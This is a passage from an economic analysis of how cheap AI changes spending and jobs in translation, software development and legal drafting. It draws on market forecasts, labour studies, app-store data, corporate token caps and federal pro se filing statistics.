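| 2019 | $53.5 billion | 7.0% |
| 2020 | $55.0 billion | 2.8% |
| 2021 | $60.5 billion | 10.0% |
| 2022 | $64.7 billion | 7.0% |
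| 2023 | $67.9 billion | 5.0% |
| 2024 | $71.7 billion | 5.6% |
| 2025 | $72.6 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $73.4 billion | 1.1% |

Revenue grew by about 6% a year until 2024, faster than the world economy, although free machine translation was already available. Growth then nearly stopped. The 2025 increase was smaller than inflation, and part of it came from a weaker dollar, which raised the dollar value of sales in other currencies. Nimdzi now forecasts $74.8 billion for 2028, down from $95.3 billion in its 2024 report.

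Other counts show the industry shrinking. Slator's *Inside the USD 30 Billion Language Solutions and AI Market* gives a much smaller total of $30.85 billion for 2025, down 2.7% that year. Traditional translation companies lost 5.1% of their revenue, while technology platforms gained almost 20%. Slator's *How Big Is the Translation Industry* recorded a 3.07% fall in 2023, when Nimdzi found growth. (Slator's totals for the two years are not comparable, because it redefined the market in between.) 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports that the Chinese industry's output value fell in 2025, though the official count leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation.

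Spending therefore rose while free translation was poor, and has been flat or falling since it became good. Some providers have hit what Nimdzi calls "a strict limit on client demand", although many in the industry had hoped for a Jevons effect, in which clients would keep their budgets and translate ten times as much. A company that sells in twelve countries has little reason to pay for a thirteenth language, however cheap it is. Orders fell in 2024 and further in 2025, even as clients demanded price cuts of up to 75%. Lower prices would normally raise orders, but the technology that made agencies cheaper also let clients translate without them.

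Nimdzi reports that companies are translating large amounts of material they used to leave in one language, and its optimistic scenario reaches $96.9 billion by 2030. But much of that extra material never goes through a translation company.

### Translators' jobs and pay

The most careful study of employment covers the years both before and after ChatGPT's release. In 2025 Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States from 2010, when Google released its Translate app, and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. People might have turned to Google because local translators were already struggling, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable, a method that relies only on differences in adoption unrelated to the local market for translators. They also ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis where no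 effect should appear. Both checks supported the result.

According to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) and notes on the study at Coconote, each 1% rise in the use of machine translation reduced growth in translator jobs by about 0.7 percentage points. Frey puts the total at about 28,000 fewer jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been. Most of these jobs were never created, since the occupation was still growing for much of that time. Demand for speakers of Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German also weakened in job advertisements, though less so in IT and engineering.

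The comparison between places may understate the loss. Translators can work from anywhere, so when a company in Chicago switches to machine translation, the person who loses the work may live in Texas. When losses spread this way, the two places look more alike than they would if translators served only local clients.

National figures have since turned from slow growth to decline. The Financial Times reports that translators' and interpreters' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and that their typical pay is consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time. These figures cover only employees. Online marketplaces, where many freelancers find work, advertised almost 50% fewer new translation projects two years after ChatGPT's launch.

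Freelancers had felt the effect of better machine translation earlier. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares translation with other work on a large online labour market before and after Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016 and 2017. It finds that customers bought fewer human translations after the switch, and that the effect was stronger for analytical texts than for cultural and emotional ones. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of such studies, reports that freelance translators also completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while their prices changed little. Freelancers on these marketplaces were hurt mostly by losing jobs, whereas agencies kept giving out work but paid less for it.

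In Sweden, 36% of translators told the trade union DIK that AI had made it harder to get work, and 46% said it was pushing down pay, according to Colliander's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (2026). One in three had changed career or considered it. In China, about 6.9 million people work in translation, up 0.9% in a year, according to 樊, but that count doesn't measure how much work each of them has.

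### Value that nobody pays translators for

The clearest evidence that cheap translation creates value outside the translation industry comes from eBay. The company built a system to translate shoppers' searches and sellers' listings. It introduced the system one language pair at a time, so economists could compare trade before and after. In *Does machine translation affect international trade?* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found that the system raised exports on eBay by 10.9%. They calculated, according to SciTechDaily, that making the world 26% smaller would have had the same effect on trade in these goods.

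A seller who exported $1,000 of goods before would, on average, export $1,109 after. The extra $109 counts as sales of goods such as camera lenses or car parts, and eBay takes its usual fee, but no translator or translation company earns anything. Some of the extra sales may have come from shoppers who would otherwise have bought elsewhere, so the world probably gained less than eBay's sellers did.

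*Breaking the Language Barriers*, a newer study, finds a similar benefit in finance. It examined American analysts who forecast the profits of companies with a lot of business abroad. After Google Translate became available for the relevant languages, the analysts' forecasts became more accurate, and they asked more questions about foreign business on calls with company managers. Analysts with few language skills or little support from their firms improved most. Here translation complements the analysts' own work, and its value shows up in better forecasts.

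Public bodies and volunteers also use translation that they could never have bought from professionals. Nimdzi describes a European Parliament tool that transcribes and translates debates into 24 languages as they happen, and an AI translation service that rescuers used after the earthquake in Myanmar. The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit, has used AI to help translate more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles.

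Human translators supplied much of the material that made this possible. For decades, agencies have kept translation memories, databases that pair sentences with their earlier translations so that nobody has to translate the same sentence twice. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) points out that these pairs are also ready-made training data, and that researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, largely on translation tasks. It argues for new rules on copyright, contracts and pay to reflect translators' contribution.

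### What buyers still pay people for

People who need a translation usually cannot read the original, so they notice clumsy sentences but not wrong ones. Machine output used to be clumsy where it was wrong, which gave even untrained readers some warning, but it now reads well throughout. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator whom Colliander quotes from a BBC report, saw an AI translation turn the Greek letter μ, for micro, into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. Ariella Baltié, who translates legal documents from English into French, checked an AI translation and found a French phrase meaning "Mrs X, wife of Y" rendered as a statement that X was marrying Y.

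Such errors are still common enough to matter. The Open Knowledge Association studied 119 of its own articles in ten language pairs, which took 1,068 hours of work. Its translators changed 27% of the AI text before publication, and three in four corrections fixed mistakes the AI had introduced. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning. Even so, false citations got through, after which Wikipedia's editors restricted several of the association's translators this spring.

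Whether a human check is worth buying depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a model makes a serious error on one page in a hundred, and a human reader always catches it. At $2.50 a page, checking is worth the price if a serious error would cost the buyer more than $250. An error in a dosage instruction could easily cost that much, but one in a product list rarely would. If a better model makes such an error on one page in a thousand, the threshold rises to $2,500, and buyers can leave many more documents unchecked. The Financial Times has heard that more companies are doing so, but Nimdzi has also seen clients go back to human checking after AI-only translations failed in public.

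In medicine, finance and law, regulation often requires buyers to keep a person involved in translation. A certified translation carries a signed statement from a named person, and customers pay for the signature as well as the words because it makes someone answerable for mistakes. (Liability is an even bigger barrier in legal drafting.) Publishers keep people involved too. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, said at the city's book fair that no reputable publisher prints a machine's draft directly (樊).

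Interpreting has held up best. Companies that sell it have a gross margin of about 32%, and Nimdzi calls it the strongest part of the industry. A doctor and a patient need to understand each other immediately, and a misunderstanding can do harm before anyone corrects it. One agency owner in China charged 3,500 yuan for a day's interpreting in 2017 and can now charge direct clients up to 8,000 for high-end work, 虎嗅网 reports. But AI subtitles have replaced interpreters at many small and medium-sized events, and interpreting orders for such events have fallen by at least 20%.

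Clients who cannot judge a translation also cannot tell how well it was checked, so an agency that pays for careful checking looks no better to them than one that doesn't, and it costs more. This helps explain why pay for correcting machine drafts keeps falling in Nimdzi's survey even though 27.6% of companies report a shortage of linguists. Experienced translators refuse the work, and less skilled people replace them. Translators who still earn good rates tend to have clients who know them personally. One translator in China takes only jobs that pay at least 250 yuan per 1,000 characters, and finds them through a reputation she built online.

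François Yvon, a researcher at the French research centre CNRS, expects the real breakthrough to come when translation systems can flag passages that may be wrong. People would then need to check only those passages, which would make checking cheaper and remove much of the remaining paid work.

### Most of the words and little of the money

AI already translates nearly all the words. Google's tools alone handle about 12 trillion a year. If the industry's $72.6 billion had all gone to human translators at 4 cents a word, close to the usual Chinese rate, they would have produced 1.8 trillion words, making AI's share about 87%. The true share must be higher, because much of that money pays for interpreting, software and the correction of machine drafts. These estimates exclude people who translate as part of another job. In China, companies deliver nearly 30% of paid jobs by machine alone and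 about 40% as corrected machine drafts, according to 樊.

AI's share of translation spending is far smaller. Colliander puts direct sales of machine translation at about $1.4 billion in 2025, or 2% of Nimdzi's total. Slator's growth rates (20% for technology platforms, -5.1% for traditional companies and -2.7% for the two together) imply that platforms had about 12% of its narrower market in 2025, or $3.6 billion. Both estimates omit the part of chatbot subscriptions that pays for translation, and the second includes software that only organises human translators' work.

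The share formula explains why AI earns so little. For texts that need a human check, the elasticity of substitution is below 1, so the person gets almost all the money. AI gets all the money for texts that nobody checks, but those texts bring in almost none. Translation companies' revenue can therefore shrink without matching growth in AI companies' revenue.

Translation's share of the economy has hardly changed so far. The language industry accounted for about 0.06% of world GDP in both 2018, when GDP was about $87 trillion, and 2025, when it was about $117 trillion. The share will fall to about 0.05% by 2030 if world GDP grows by 5% a year in current dollars and the industry reaches $76.1 billion, Nimdzi's main forecast. It would fall faster if machines became reliable enough to interpret in hospitals and courts, because interpreting has kept the industry from shrinking.

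## Software: the largest paid use of AI

Businesses pay more for AI coding than for any other work AI does for them, although AI writes only part of the world's code. Machine translation brings in little revenue, even though it handles most of the world's translated words. According to Rojas (2026), *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, companies spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, and two sellers took 70% of it. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts all business spending on AI at $177 billion, which would make coding's share about 19%. (Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, a leading seller of coding tools.) In Kharazian's payment data for American firms, software engineering accounts for more than half of AI spending, so the two sources probably count different things.

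Coding also uses a large share of tokens. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025) reports that programming grew from 11% of tokens on its marketplace in May 2025 to about 50% that November.

The best-documented product is Anthropic's Claude Code. Its annualised revenue, meaning a year's revenue at the current rate, had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) reports that it passed $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June. The June figure was about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Coding's total share must be higher, because other companies' coding tools also run on Anthropic's models.

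Developers cost far more to supply with AI than other office workers. Anthropic's stock market filing puts the average for business users who don't code at under $75 a month (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Microsoft found some of its engineers using $500 to $2,000 worth of Claude Code alone each month, according to *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流* (张). For an engineer who costs an employer $200,000 a year, $2,000 a month of AI would add 12% to that cost.

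Code suits AI sellers better than translation does. Buyers of a translation usually can't tell whether it is right, but a developer can run a program and see whether it works. An agent can do the same, so it can retry after failures without anyone reading its drafts, and each attempt uses more tokens.

### Programs that nobody wrote

People who expect demand for software to be elastic point to the many useful programs that were never written because they would have cost too much. Developers are expensive, so companies have mostly built or bought programs that many people use or that save a great deal of money. Smaller jobs stayed in spreadsheets and on paper.

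A hypothetical plumbing company wants a program to match job sheets with parts orders. The program would save the office manager four hours a week, worth $30 an hour, or about $18,700 over three years. A contractor would charge $50,000 to write it, so the owner doesn't buy it. Once an AI agent can write it for $500, it is worth buying.

The code is only one of the costs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) also lists checking the program, moving data into it, hosting it, maintaining it, and the expected cost of its failures. The company's calculation below uses modest guesses for most of these.

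| Cost over three years | A contractor writes it | An AI agent writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | $50,000 | $500 |
| Checking that it works | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Hosting and repairs | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Expected cost of failures | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $55,600 | $6,100 |

The tool is now worth building, so the company spends $6,100 instead of nothing. But a company that would have paid the contractor now spends $49,500 less. Total spending on such tools stays level only if companies build about nine times as many. The code became 99% cheaper and the finished tool 89% cheaper, and the AI company receives only 8% of the $6,100.

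Whether nine times as many tools are worth building depends on how many ideas are worth between $6,100 and $55,600 to somebody. Ideas like these, from small businesses and single departments, correspond to curtains in Bessen's ranking of the uses of cloth. There are probably a great many such ideas, since small firms far outnumber large ones, but nobody has counted them.

Surveys offer some support for the idea that people are building software they would not have bought. Malo and colleagues report that 13,338 developers described the software they build in-house in the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. About 77% build small scripts and 63% build tools for their own team, while only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid supplier.

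Some organisations do build software instead of buying it, though. In a survey of 1,719 respondents from 97 countries, conducted by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its own staff could make what they needed with coding agents. The survey question doesn't distinguish between skipping a $10 subscription and skipping a million-dollar contract.

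### More code and more apps

The price of routine coding has fallen fast. Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the 225 programming exercises in the Aider benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later.

The quantity of code has grown fast too. Developers uploaded changes to GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their projects, 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after years of growth averaging 15%. New public repositories (each holds one project's code) rose by 67% over the previous twelve months. In September 2026, a GitHub search found 16.5 million public commits (saved sets of changes) that credited an AI tool, about 20 times as many as a year before. The true number is higher because many developers don't credit the tool they used. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) found traces of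 coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects within months of the tools' release.

Cheap AI may not explain all of this growth. In the software registries that Malo and colleagues examined, the number of new packages grew faster after coding agents arrived in February 2025. But the date that best fits the change differs by registry, and some of the new entries may be spam.

Commit counts are weak evidence of whether anyone wanted the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked new programs in the stores where people download them. Their study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, is separate from Demirer's work on the token market.

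| Store | New apps a month before coding agents | New apps a month in 2026 | Total use of new apps in their first three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 | about 100,000 | roughly flat |
| Google Play | 42,000, after a long decline | about 60,000 | roughly flat |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 | about 13,000 | falling, as it was before |

Apple doesn't publish download counts, so the study uses the number of ratings for Apple's store and installs for the other two. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Among Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

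Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly do not reach users, and they rule out that people gained by finding apps better suited to them. The second conclusion goes a little too far. If the number of new Apple apps doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings still rose by a third. Total use could stay flat because each of these apps had fewer users, as one would expect if people moved from popular apps to more specialised ones. People's time on their phones is also limited, so consumer apps face the same limit on attention as text and video.

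These figures would not include the plumbing company's tool, which has one user and is not listed in any store. The evidence from app stores therefore weighs against elastic demand for consumer software but has little bearing on software that businesses write for themselves.

### What businesses spend on software and developers

So far, national accounts show a shift toward buying software rather than building it, though they might not capture a move in the other direction. Malo and colleagues found that packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms write for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. Total software investment grew by about 9% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis figures given earlier.

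Statisticians value in-house software by what a firm pays the people who write it, so the figure stays the same if an agent lets the same developers write five times as many programs. If the plumbing company's office manager has an agent build a tool, the accounts record almost nothing. The figures can rule out a collapse in purchases of packaged software, but not a large increase in private tools.

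Employment at American software publishers was 652,900 in August 2026, less than 2% below its peak in November 2022. Job postings for software developers have fallen much further. An index of them stood at 234 in February 2022, 143 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 78 in October 2026. More than half of the fall came before ChatGPT, when interest rates were rising and companies were reversing their pandemic hiring. Postings have risen 16% since January 2025, as coding agents have spread. This is evidence against the view that agents simply replace developers, though postings might have recovered faster without them.

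Junior developers seem to have done worse. Malo and colleagues cite job-advertisement data, collected by Westby and colleagues, that show a weaker market for junior software roles. Employers might prefer senior staff because, according to a study in the journal *Science*, only experienced programmers became more productive with AI, although less experienced ones used it most. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that the researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code, then applied it to more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers. They found that AI had helped write about a third of new functions in the United States by the end of 2024.

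By contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that coding tools raised the output of less active developers by a larger percentage than that of very active ones. Both findings can be true, because an experienced developer may post little on GitHub and because Demirer's study covers the much stronger agents of 2025. Neither study measures pay.

The market for freelancers is more like the market for translators. In its latest quarter, the online marketplace Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers and 15.5% less marketplace revenue than a year earlier, and its managers partly blamed AI. Its rival Upwork lost 4.1% of its clients. Both sell many services besides programming, so it is unknown how much of these declines is due to coding agents.

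### Review as the weak link

Writing code is one step in producing software. Somebody also has to decide what the program should do, review the changes, test them, fit them into the existing system and maintain the result. If a person must spend a fixed amount of time on each change after the code is written, that time limits the gain from free code.

Suppose a change takes one developer four hours to write and another two hours to review, test and merge.

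| Hours to write | Hours to review | Total hours per change | Changes from the same staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

If writing code were free, output would triple, and it could rise further only if AI also shortened review. If machine-written changes take longer to review, output would only double. Reviews may well take longer, since Robbes and Matricon found that commits made with agents' help are larger than those people write alone.

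In the same example, the number of developer jobs depends on how much demand for software changes responds to price. If writing the code costs nothing, developers only review, and the staff cost of a change falls to a third of what it was. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, companies order 5.2 times as many changes, and developers' total hours rise by 73%. With an elasticity of 0.5, companies order 1.7 times as many, and total hours fall by 42%.

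To measure how much of the gain gets through, Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They used public traces and Microsoft's internal records to see when each developer began using three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone. They compared each new user with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because once agents had spread, developers who appeared not to use them might have been using them privately.

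| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished versions | 1.3 times |

People often try a new tool when they are about to start a busy stretch of work, which would make any tool look productive. To test for this, the researchers ran the same comparison on two products without AI. One showed no lasting effect, and the other showed a 23% rise in commits, compared with about 109% for agents that work alongside a developer. The bias is therefore probably real but too small to explain the result. The releases figure excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot publish releases themselves, so it may be somewhat low. AI also tends to write longer code, which inflates the first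 row but hardly affects the others.

They then fitted a simple model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was 0.25, which makes them strong complements. With the fitted values, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents that work alongside developers have already raised releases by 20%, because they also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. The limit therefore rises as agents take over more stages, and Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow. They call the model highly stylised, and it has only two parameters, so the exact value of 0.25 deserves less weight than the pattern in the table.

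Better models account for much of the progress. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain held steady for months and then jumped when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Some older results are out of date for the same reason, such as a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced developers were 19% less productive with early-2025 tools than without them.

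Maintenance costs come later, so a study that lasts a few months can easily miss them. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared projects before and after they adopted coding agents, using projects without agents as a control. Where the agent was a project's first AI tool, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%, but an automatic checker also found 18% more potential faults. Where developers already used AI in their code editors, the agent brought no measurable speed-up.

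The Craft suite, an open-source project, shows that software can have a lot of code and still be far from finished. In autumn 2026, its developers set out to recreate Photoshop, Word, Excel and nine other well-known programs. Malo and colleagues counted 2.6 million lines of code after twelve days of public work, with AI credited on at least 61% of commits. According to the project's own plans, the typical application is 50% ready for real work.

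### Companies that cap their developers' AI use

Many of the heaviest users have begun to ration AI. Uber now limits employees to $1,500 a month for each tool, and 张 lists Walmart, Meta and AT&T among other companies with limits. Microsoft, which sells coding tools itself, has also introduced limits (Moore 2026, *Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for*). In October, Apple cut the daily allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200 (Blake 2026, *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*). Even the lower limit allows each of them to spend $50,000 over 250 working days.

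Some companies are not cutting back; Databricks, a data software company, sets no limit for its engineers. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, spoke to more than 50 business customers and concluded that budgets are now normal. They also found that the stories about Meta and Uber are overstated and stem from poor incentives that other firms did not share. Hale (2026), in *Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone*, reports a forecast that AI coding costs will pass developers' salaries by 2028. To match the cost of an engineer at $200,000 a year, AI spending would have to reach four times Apple's new limit.

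The caps may mean that companies already have most of the AI-written code they can use. Limited capacity for code review supports this reading, since a team gains little from generating changes it can't check. The slowdown in Claude Code, which grew by only 5.2% in the four weeks to August 10, also supports it. Huxiu attributes the slowdown to Anthropic having already signed up most of the developers who were easy to win over.

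Alternatively, companies may still want more work from AI but have found cheaper ways to get it. AT&T cut the cost of its advanced AI tasks by up to 56% by sending each request to the cheapest suitable model, according to Blake, and it wants open-source models to handle 60% to 70% of its use, up from 40%. The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* describes other large companies doing the same. OpenRouter reports that the price of tokens used by agents on its platform, where programming was the biggest use, fell from $1.00 per million in early January to $0.12 in November, while use by agents kept climbing.

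AI use can also grow under a dollar cap if the cost per task falls. According to Anthropic's filing, its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. An engineer who switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could do as much with $200 as with $333 before, so Apple's lower allowance might buy more work than the old one.

The second reading fits the evidence better for now. Claude Code's growth slowed, but OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, grew by 20.8% over the same four weeks, which makes a saturated market look less likely. The caps also suggest that engineers still want to use more, because otherwise they would not need a cap. They do show that employers think the last few hundred dollars of use were worth less than they cost. Some of that low-value use is to be expected when companies such as Amazon rank staff by how many tokens they use.

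Cheaper models can still shrink AI companies' revenue if customers respond like a firm that gets the same work for 56% less and buys no more of it, a price elasticity near zero. But Anthropic's total revenue has grown despite price cuts. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports the company's estimate that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion over the same period, so other factors added about $6 billion. An unknown part of that came from better models and new customers. The five largest customers provide about a quarter of revenue, so a few decisions like AT&T's could quickly slow Anthropic's growth.

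## Legal drafting: demand shaped by rules, courts and opponents

A contract, unlike a program, may not be properly tested until years later, when the parties get into a dispute. Clients pay lawyers to write the text, to foresee that dispute and to take responsibility for mistakes. AI has made the writing very cheap, yet American law firms are charging record rates and working more hours.

### What the client pays for

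Suppose a company pays a law firm $10,000 for a supply contract. The breakdown below is invented.

| Part of the bill | Now | Drafting is free | Drafting is free but checking takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what the client needs, and advising | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Drafting | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Checking the draft | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Negotiating with the other side | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
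| Insurance and responsibility for errors | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $10,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 |

If drafting were free, a legal bill would fall by 30% to 40%. Cheaper AI could hardly lower it further after that, just as free code does not shorten code review. A model that rewrote a 50-page contract a hundred times would use about 3.3 million tokens, which would cost between 50 cents and $13 at the prices developers paid in late 2025. Legal users paid some of the lowest of those prices.

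Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could automate 44% of legal tasks, according to Terms.law's *AI & The Future Demand for Legal Services*. If those tasks made up 44% of the cost, automating them all would cut the price by a little less than half. The estimate predates today's models, but even if the share were 80%, the price would fall only fivefold.

After a 40% price cut, clients with a price elasticity of 0.5 would buy 29% more contracts and spend 23% less in total. With an elasticity of 1.5, they would buy 2.2 times as many and spend 29% more.

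### Elasticity for households and for companies

Good estimates of that elasticity are scarce. Schroeter, Smith and Cox (1987), in *Advertising and Competition in Routine Legal Service Markets*, used data on lawyers' fees and advertising in 17 American metropolitan areas to study three routine services. They estimated the elasticity facing a single law firm. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, just as demand for an AI model is less elastic than demand facing any one company that sells it.

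Price indexes give indirect evidence about household demand. Legal Evolution (2018) found that legal prices had risen nearly twice as fast as prices in general, while legal services took a shrinking share of household spending. If income elasticity is 1 and nothing else changed, this implies a price elasticity above 1.

Most of the recorded fall came in 1997, when the US Bureau of Labor Statistics updated its basket of goods for the first time in several years and the share dropped from 0.480% to 0.329%. The bureau holds quantities fixed between updates, so it had calculated the higher figure as if households were still buying as much legal help as before. They were buying about 31% less, relative to everything else in the basket. The decline had probably built up over years, and some of it may have been unrelated to price, for example if fewer people needed a lawyer.

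Many people cannot afford any help. Hadfield (2012), in *The Cost of Law*, argued that legal advice before a problem arises is effectively out of reach for almost everyone except larger organisations. Terms.law cites a 2022 finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that 92% of civil legal problems get inadequate help or none. (The corporation's survey was about people on low incomes.)

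Unmet need on this scale leaves room for a large rise in the number of problems handled, but not necessarily in spending. If everyone with a problem got help, that number would rise 12.5-fold, from 8% to 100% of problems. Total spending would rise only if the price per problem fell by less than 92%, so a $5,000 service would still have to cost more than $400. A chatbot subscription costs far less than that. But legal aid is free to the client, so for many of these people even a small payment would be new spending.

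Companies seem to respond to legal prices mostly by changing who does the work. In the third quarter of 2025, Thomson Reuters found large corporate clients moving work to law firms with lower rates. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, businesses relied less on outside firms and more on their own lawyers after the 2008 financial crisis, and law firms cut staff and changed their pricing. More than a decade later, legal prices were still rising more slowly than before the crisis. A company's total need for legal work depends more on its deals, disputes and regulators than on price, so corporate demand is probably inelastic in the short run.

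### Revenue, hours and rates in 2026

The price of a lawyer's time has not fallen, so nobody has yet seen how clients would respond if it did. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) found that hours worked rose 2.7% in a year while hourly rates rose 7.0%, so demand at any given price must have increased, as it did for computers.

Wells Fargo, which surveys more than 140 firms, found even faster growth. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that hours rose 4.8%, so firms earned about 7% more per hour. Some of the new work came from the AI boom, since lawyers draw up the contracts for building and financing data centres. That work could disappear if the investment stops. Firms were also waiting longer to be paid, and their unbilled work and unpaid bills grew by 17.7%.

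Demand for legal work was on pace for its strongest year since 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026), although in January LawSites (2026) had reported projections of a steep drop and a possible contraction by the middle of the year. Associates, the junior lawyers who do much of the drafting, worked more hours, while equity partners, who share in the profits, worked fewer. If AI were already replacing junior lawyers on a large scale, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

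US legal employment also reached a record high in October, when the industry added 2,400 jobs (Law360, *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*). In Britain, the accounting firm PwC found that the top 100 law firms are still growing, although the ten largest are widening their lead and new kinds of competitor may be a "strategic blind spot" (Rose 2026, *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms*).

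Companies may be using AI to bring some legal work in-house, but at large American law firms new work has more than replaced any they have lost. Midsize firms are doing less well, and their hours per lawyer are falling.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

The clearest response to cheap drafting comes from people without lawyers. To file a federal lawsuit alone, a person must choose the right court, set out the facts and name a legal theory. Amateurs find this hard, but they can easily ask a chatbot for help. A Google software manager named Zhong, who speaks English as a second language, sued with his son over the treatment of Asian American applicants. He called AI "a game changer" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

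In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. They also matched cases to 46 million docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing, and ran an AI-text detector on a sample of 1,600 complaints.

| | Before AI tools spread | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a self-represented party, per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (2025) |
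| Share of all cases | about 11% | 16.8% (2025) |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, self-represented cases | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, other cases | 18.2 | 22.5 (mid-2025) |
| Complaints containing AI-written text | 0.1% | 18.0% (early 2026) |

The share had stayed near 11% for about two decades, through the Great Recession and several waves of litigation. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, mostly in cases where the complaint is a large part of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure. There was hardly any growth in patent and securities cases, which need long expert work.

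Some of these plaintiffs would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and others would not have sued. Shah and Levy describe the choice with a simple model. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a lawyer charges $10,000. One worker expects to win $20,000 with a lawyer and $12,000 alone, and puts the trouble of doing it herself at $5,000. The lawyer is worth $13,000 to her ($8,000 in extra winnings plus $5,000 of trouble avoided), so she hires one. If AI cuts the trouble to $1,000 and raises what she expects to win alone to $13,000, the lawyer is worth only $8,000, and she files alone. A second worker, who faces the same trouble, could win $6,000 with a lawyer or $4,000 alone. Before AI he would not sue, because the lawyer's fee and the trouble of filing alone each exceed what he could win. Once AI cuts the trouble to $1,000, he files alone.

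Law firms lose revenue when someone who would have hired a lawyer files alone, but not when someone files who otherwise wouldn't have sued. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the average number of cases filed each quarter by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 4,152 before ChatGPT's release to 6,423 after it, while cases with lawyers fell by about 1,000. Even if all 1,000 of those plaintiffs had filed without lawyers instead, they would account for less than half of the increase. The fall in cases with lawyers probably has other causes too, because in one of the two main groups of cases it began before ChatGPT.

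It is uncertain how much of the surge AI caused. The timing is consistent with AI playing a role. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share rose by about 0.08 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by 3 points a year afterward. But the AI-written text detected in complaints accounts for only part of the growth. About 35% of recent self-represented filings are additional to the old level, while Cohen-Sasson's measure flags only 13.9% of freely written complaints as likely written by AI. That measure would miss people who rewrite a chatbot's advice in their own words.

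Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy credit AI with too much and blame people for using the one kind of help they can afford. It correctly notes that their study cannot prove causation, which Shah and Levy acknowledge. But it wrongly describes the 1,600 complaints as the work of people without lawyers. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and probably too few from people representing themselves, so the 18% may understate how much people without lawyers use AI.

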